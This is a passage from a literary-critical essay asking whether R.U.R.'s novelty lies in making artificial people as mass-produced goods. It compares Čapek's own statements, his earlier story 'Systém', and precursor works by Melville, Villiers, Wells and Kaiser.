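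Neither critic thinks Čapek invented everything in the play. Catalano lists the artificial creature, the island, the factory and the society of the future as familiar elements of utopian writing. The claim to test is therefore only that mass-producing artificial people for sale changes the story itself, beyond adding more characters.

### Čapek on industry

The best support for the claim is Čapek's article "The Meaning of R.U.R.", published in the London *Saturday Review* on 21 July 1923. A month earlier, George Bernard Shaw, G. K. Chesterton and the politician Commander Kenworthy had publicly debated the play at the London theatre that staged it. Čapek thought they had concentrated too much on the Robots. He replied that he had wanted to write two comedies in one, a comedy of science and a comedy of truth.

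The comedy of science begins with the two Rossums. The uncle wants to prove that God is unnecessary. The nephew, in the English text that Jordan quotes, "is not concerned to prove, but to manufacture". Čapek argued that once the medieval idea of the homunculus becomes an industry, nobody can stop the machinery, because stopping it would ruin the thousands of people who depend on it. It has to run faster and faster, although it destroys hundreds of thousands of others. He concluded that "the product of the human brain has escaped the control of human hands". In his view, the people who believe they control industry are controlled by it, and they must go on producing Robots even though, or perhaps because, Robots have become a war industry.

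None of this applies to a rabbi or a student with one creature. Loew has no customers, and no one's job depends on Victor's chemistry. But Čapek wrote the article three years after he finished the play, in reply to a debate. In an earlier article, from 1921, he gave a different explanation. He said that the story had made him write, especially the two acts in which a handful of people wait for the end with their heads held high, and that technology and progress had mainly helped him to portray humanity. The argument about industry may have become clearer to him after the premiere, so it helps to look at what he wrote before the play.

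### Workers before Robots

In 1908 Karel and Josef Čapek published a short story called "Systém". In it, John Andrew Ripraton, a factory owner and planter, explains his method of re-educating people, by which he hopes to produce an ideal worker with the mock-scientific name *Operarius utilis Ripratoni*, "Ripraton's useful worker". Some of the workers become human again, rebel and murder his family. Horáková notes that critics often call "Systém" the original version of *R.U.R.* The comparison is strong, because the story has the factory, the worker reduced to a tool and the massacre twelve years before the play. But it has no artificial people, while in *R.U.R.*, as Horáková points out, the factory both makes the Robots and uses them as workers.

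Čapek also named Taylorism as a starting point for *R.U.R.* He wrote in the theatre magazine *Jeviště* on 30 March 1922 that he had split off this secondary idea from "the Ants" and begun to write the Robots. Taylorism is the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor's management method, which divides work into timed, standard motions to raise output. "The Ants" is an act of *The Insect Play*, which both Čapek brothers wrote. A blind ant counts to four over and over so that the others work in time, and an engineer gets more work out of them by speeding up the count. *The Insect Play* came out in 1921, after *R.U.R.*, so Čapek's account can only be right if the brothers had thought of the ants by early 1920, which is quite possible, though his word is the only evidence for it.

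The play makes the connection with Taylorism plausible. Domin, the factory's director, explains that a man feels happy, plays the violin and likes to go for a walk, but needs none of this to weave or calculate. "The best sort of worker is the cheapest worker," he tells Helena. Taylor tried to remove unnecessary movements from people's work, and young Rossum goes further by replacing the people with Robots. Jordan also sees a criticism of the efficiency movement in the managers' measure of a Robot's output as the work of two and a half men.

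Čapek told a third story in the London *Evening Standard* on 2 June 1924. He said he had taken an uncomfortable tram ride from the suburbs into the centre of Prague, with passengers packed inside and on the steps, less like sheep than like machines. He began to think of people as machines and spent the journey looking for a word for a man who could work but not think.

Čapek gave different accounts of where he got the idea for the Robots, probably because he had to explain it so often, and the one about the tram does not fit very well with the one about the ants. But both are about crowds of ordinary people or insects behaving mechanically, and neither involves a scientist creating life. "Systém" shows that this was an old concern of the brothers, not something Čapek thought up for interviewers. It suggests that he started with the worker and added the artificial body later.

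### What changes when the creature is a product

The play opens with Domin dictating a business letter to Sulla, his Robot typist. In it, he refuses liability for Robots damaged in transit. The next letter confirms a Hamburg firm's order for fifteen thousand Robots, a full day's output. Posters on his wall advertise Robots for the tropics at 150 dollars each.

Čapek has Busman, the commercial director, give most of the figures. A Robot costs 120 dollars with its clothes. Fifteen years earlier it cost ten thousand. Running one costs less than three quarters of a cent an hour, including food. Factories that buy Robots cut their costs, and the others go bankrupt. The company is putting half a million Robots on the Argentine pampas to grow wheat. A loaf of bread in Europe already costs two cents, and Busman expects it to cost a tenth of a cent in five years. Even the best Robots wear out after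 about twenty years, so customers will always have to order more.

Given these figures, the danger spreads because employers cannot refuse to buy Robots while their competitors are buying them. Governments buy Robots too, and the company does not decide how they use them. When governments turn Robots into soldiers, Domin calls the wars a transitional stage that the company had expected. A Golem's master is responsible for what it does, whereas a Robot's manufacturer, its owner and, if it has one, its commanding officer can each blame the others.

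Mass production also means that nobody is in a position to stop making Robots. In act one Helena asks Gall, the head of research, whether anyone is urging the company to stop. He answers that it would be suicide, because "all the people would lynch him". People no longer work, and without Robots they would have to start again, if they still could. When Victor Frankenstein destroys his second creature, only the first one objects, whereas Rossum's would face objections from its customers and from its shareholders, whose dividends Alquist blames for the end of mankind.

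Helena ends production by burning the manuscript, but the company has already sold too many Robots for that to save anyone on the island. The managers' plan had the same weakness. They meant to sail away with the manuscript and leave the factory idle for a month. They expected the Robots to give in by then, because they assumed Robots would worry about future supplies as customers do.

### Two explanations of the revolt

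The managers' dispute over what caused the revolt also bears on how new the story is. Gall blames the Robots he altered, while Busman blames the number of Robots. Busman says a revolt was bound to happen once Robots were stronger than people, and that every "miserable, greedy, dirty new order" added a pebble to the avalanche. He laughs at the idea that a managing director, rather than supply and demand, controls production.

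If Gall is right, *R.U.R.* is a fairly traditional story in which a scientist interferes with his creatures and they turn on him. Busman's explanation would make it a different kind of story, because no experiment has to go wrong. In his account, the company makes a product that works, and people keep buying it until it destroys them.

Busman's figure of one altered Robot in a million does not quite fit the play's other numbers. Gall altered a few hundred, so there would have to be a few hundred million Robots. At the fifteen thousand a day that Domin mentions in the introductory scene, the factory would need almost fifty-five years to make three hundred million. Either output has risen enormously in the ten years since that scene, or Busman is exaggerating. The figure matters little if Stepney is right that the altered Robots led and the rest obeyed.

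Domin's plan for "national Robots" is better evidence for Busman's view. Late in act one, when the managers believe the revolt is over, Domin announces that the company will build a factory in every country. Each will make Robots of a different colour and language, and people will train them to hate the Robots from all the other factories. Domin has not yet heard Gall's confession. He is responding to the Le Havre union's appeal to the Robots of the world, and he sees the danger in making Robots "universal", as the company's name describes them. Because the factory makes all its Robots alike, they can recognise one another as a group with the same interests. The maker of a single creature could not have made this mistake, which Gall calls crucial in act two as he looks out at a hundred thousand identical faces.

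Čapek's 1923 article also supports Busman's account. It describes an industry that nobody can stop, which is close to Busman's avalanche, and does not mention Gall's experiments. Čapek nevertheless refused to choose between his characters. He explained that the comedy of truth was that everyone in the play is right, apparently even the Robots. Domin is right that technology frees people from hard labour, Alquist that it degrades them, and Busman that only industry can meet modern needs, while Helena is right to fear the whole inhuman machinery.

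The plot gives more support to Gall. Sulla and Marius, the ordinary Robots in the introductory scene, do what people tell them. The Robots who change the course of events, Radius, Damon, Primus and Robot Helena, are all Gall's work. Similarly, Ripraton's workers in "Systém" rebel when their humanity returns. Catalano and Horáková are right that the Robots are serial beings, but Čapek still needed exceptional individuals to lead them, argue with people and fall in love. He built the new story about production around an older one about a creature that wakes up.

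### Earlier artificial people

Most of the famous artificial people before the Robots were one of a kind, and few had jobs. In the Greek myth of Pygmalion, a sculptor falls in love with his statue of a woman and the goddess Aphrodite brings it to life. Holý sees an echo of this myth in Robot Helena, whom Gall modelled on Helena, and writes that Gall admits he began his experiments out of love. In the play, Gall insists that he did it for himself, as an experiment, and it is Domin who says that he loves her. The play still echoes the myth, but Gall shudders at the thought that Robot Helena might wake, because she might want to kill him for having made her. He also says three times that she is no good for anything, a serious failing in a factory product.

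The mechanical figures that the Swiss clockmaker Pierre Jaquet-Droz and his son Henri-Louis built around 1770 could write, draw and play music, but they were showpieces. The idea of replacing labour is much older. Horáková quotes Aristotle's *Politics*, where he says that if tools could do their own work, by obeying or anticipating someone's will, a master craftsman would need no assistants and a master no slaves. Domin makes the same promise to Helena. Aristotle's tools have no human shape, and he does not consider whether they might object.

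Several nineteenth-century stories come closer to the play. In Herman Melville's "The Bell-Tower" (1855), the architect Bannadonna builds a mechanical figure to strike the hours on a great bell. It kills him because he is standing in its way, absorbed in his work, when it moves to strike one o'clock. According to the narrator, Bannadonna supposedly saw the figure as the first model for a much more capable slave and dreamed of "stocking the earth with a new serf". The phrase closely anticipates *R.U.R.*, whose word "robot" comes from *robota*, the labour a serf owed his lord. But Bannadonna never makes the new serfs, and the one figure he does build follows its instructions exactly.

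Auguste Villiers de l'Isle-Adam came even closer to Čapek's factory in his novel *L'Ève future* (1886). A fictional Thomas Edison builds an artificial woman, Hadaly, to replace an English lord's disappointing fiancée. Edison explains that only the first android was difficult. Now that he has the formula, workmen can make thousands, and some industrialist will soon open a factory for ideals. Villiers thought of serial manufacture thirty-four years before Čapek, but used it only for a passing joke. Edison makes a single android for a friend, and she is lost at sea. The novel never shows what a world full of Hadalys would be like.

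H. G. Wells supplied other parts. In *The Island of Doctor Moreau* (1896), a scientist on a remote island carves animals into something like human beings. He has made nearly a hundred and twenty, about half of whom survive, and one kills him. The setting, the large number and the maker's death all recall *R.U.R.*, but Moreau sells nothing and works only for research. Wells's *The First Men in the Moon* (1901) is closer in spirit. Its insect-like moon dwellers shape their young for particular jobs. Cavor, a scientist left behind among them, reports seeing some squeezed into jars so that they will grow up to mind machines. These moon workers are more like Ripraton's workers and Čapek's ants than like the Robots, since they are born and not manufactured.

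A general uprising was not new either. In William Grove's novel *The Wreck of a World* (1889), machines learn to reproduce themselves, which Čapek's Robots cannot do, and turn on humanity. Grove's machines do not look human, so his novel has none of the confusion between people and Robots on which Čapek's first scene depends. According to Tassanyi's history of the literary robot, armies of robots controlled by the powerful also appeared in fiction before 1910.

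The factory that nobody can stop has a more recent precedent in *Gas*, a play by the German dramatist Georg Kaiser about a disaster in a gigantic plant that supplies energy to the whole world. Čapek could have seen it in Prague, where it was performed in German in May 1919 and in Czech that October, a few months before he finished *R.U.R.* The plant explodes although the formula is correct. The owner refuses to rebuild it and offers the workers land to farm, but they choose to go back to making gas, which the state needs for its armaments. This plot is very close to what Čapek wrote about industry in 1923. Kaiser's play has no artificial people, and Holý suggests Kaiser only as a possible inspiration, but of all these works *Gas* is the most likely source.

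### How new was it?

The first Italian critics of the play disagreed about how original it was. Ruggero Vasari, a Futurist writer who had seen it in Berlin and again in Paris, complained in April 1924 that it had little originality. He wrote that Jules Verne, Wells and "recently Grau" had already prepared people for such machine-men, and with more imagination. He gave Čapek credit only for bringing the subject to the theatre. The play reminded Taulero Zulberti, who introduced it to Italian readers in 1922, of the homunculus in Goethe's *Faust*, a tiny man whom a scholar makes in a glass flask. Zulberti thought Čapek had done the same thing, except that he produced his people in series, by the hundred and the thousand.

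Vasari named no titles. "Grau" is almost certainly the Spanish dramatist Jacinto Grau, whose *El señor de Pigmalión* has life-size puppets that rebel against their maker and kill him. It was staged in Paris in 1923, so it may well have prepared the audience around Vasari. But Grau published it in 1921, after *R.U.R.*, and it cannot count against Čapek's originality. Vasari's point about Wells is fairer. His concession about the theatre is too generous if he meant artificial people in general, because earlier plays, including *Faust* and Holitscher's *Der Golem* (1908), already had them.

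Zulberti's remark is more useful because he identified the change that Čapek would describe a year later, also using the homunculus. Reviewers in the United States and Britain noticed it too, and several described it in commercial terms. In a 1922 review reprinted in Blackbird (2022), Heywood Broun wrote that the Robots were turned out "by the millions" and sold all over the world. The columnist in the Nevada State Journal wrote of Frankenstein's business on a "wholesale scale", and the London reviewer in The Spectator (1923) observed that the nephew "saw that there was money in the idea".

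The difference is more than one of quantity, though Zulberti's version still makes it sound that way. A thousand copies of Goethe's homunculus would remain curiosities in flasks. None of these earlier works shows artificial people being sold as ordinary goods, at a price that falls until everyone can afford them. Melville and Villiers imagined large numbers only as a future possibility, while Čapek's play opens with orders already coming in.

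The artificial worker, the remote laboratory, the revolt and the runaway factory had all appeared separately before 1920, but *R.U.R.* was new in combining them. Čapek also appears to have been the first to add a market in artificial people, although a forgotten story may have done so earlier. The market changes how the catastrophe happens. Bannadonna is careless and Moreau is cruel, but the customers who bring about the end of the world in *R.U.R.* only want cheaper labour, and most have never seen the island.
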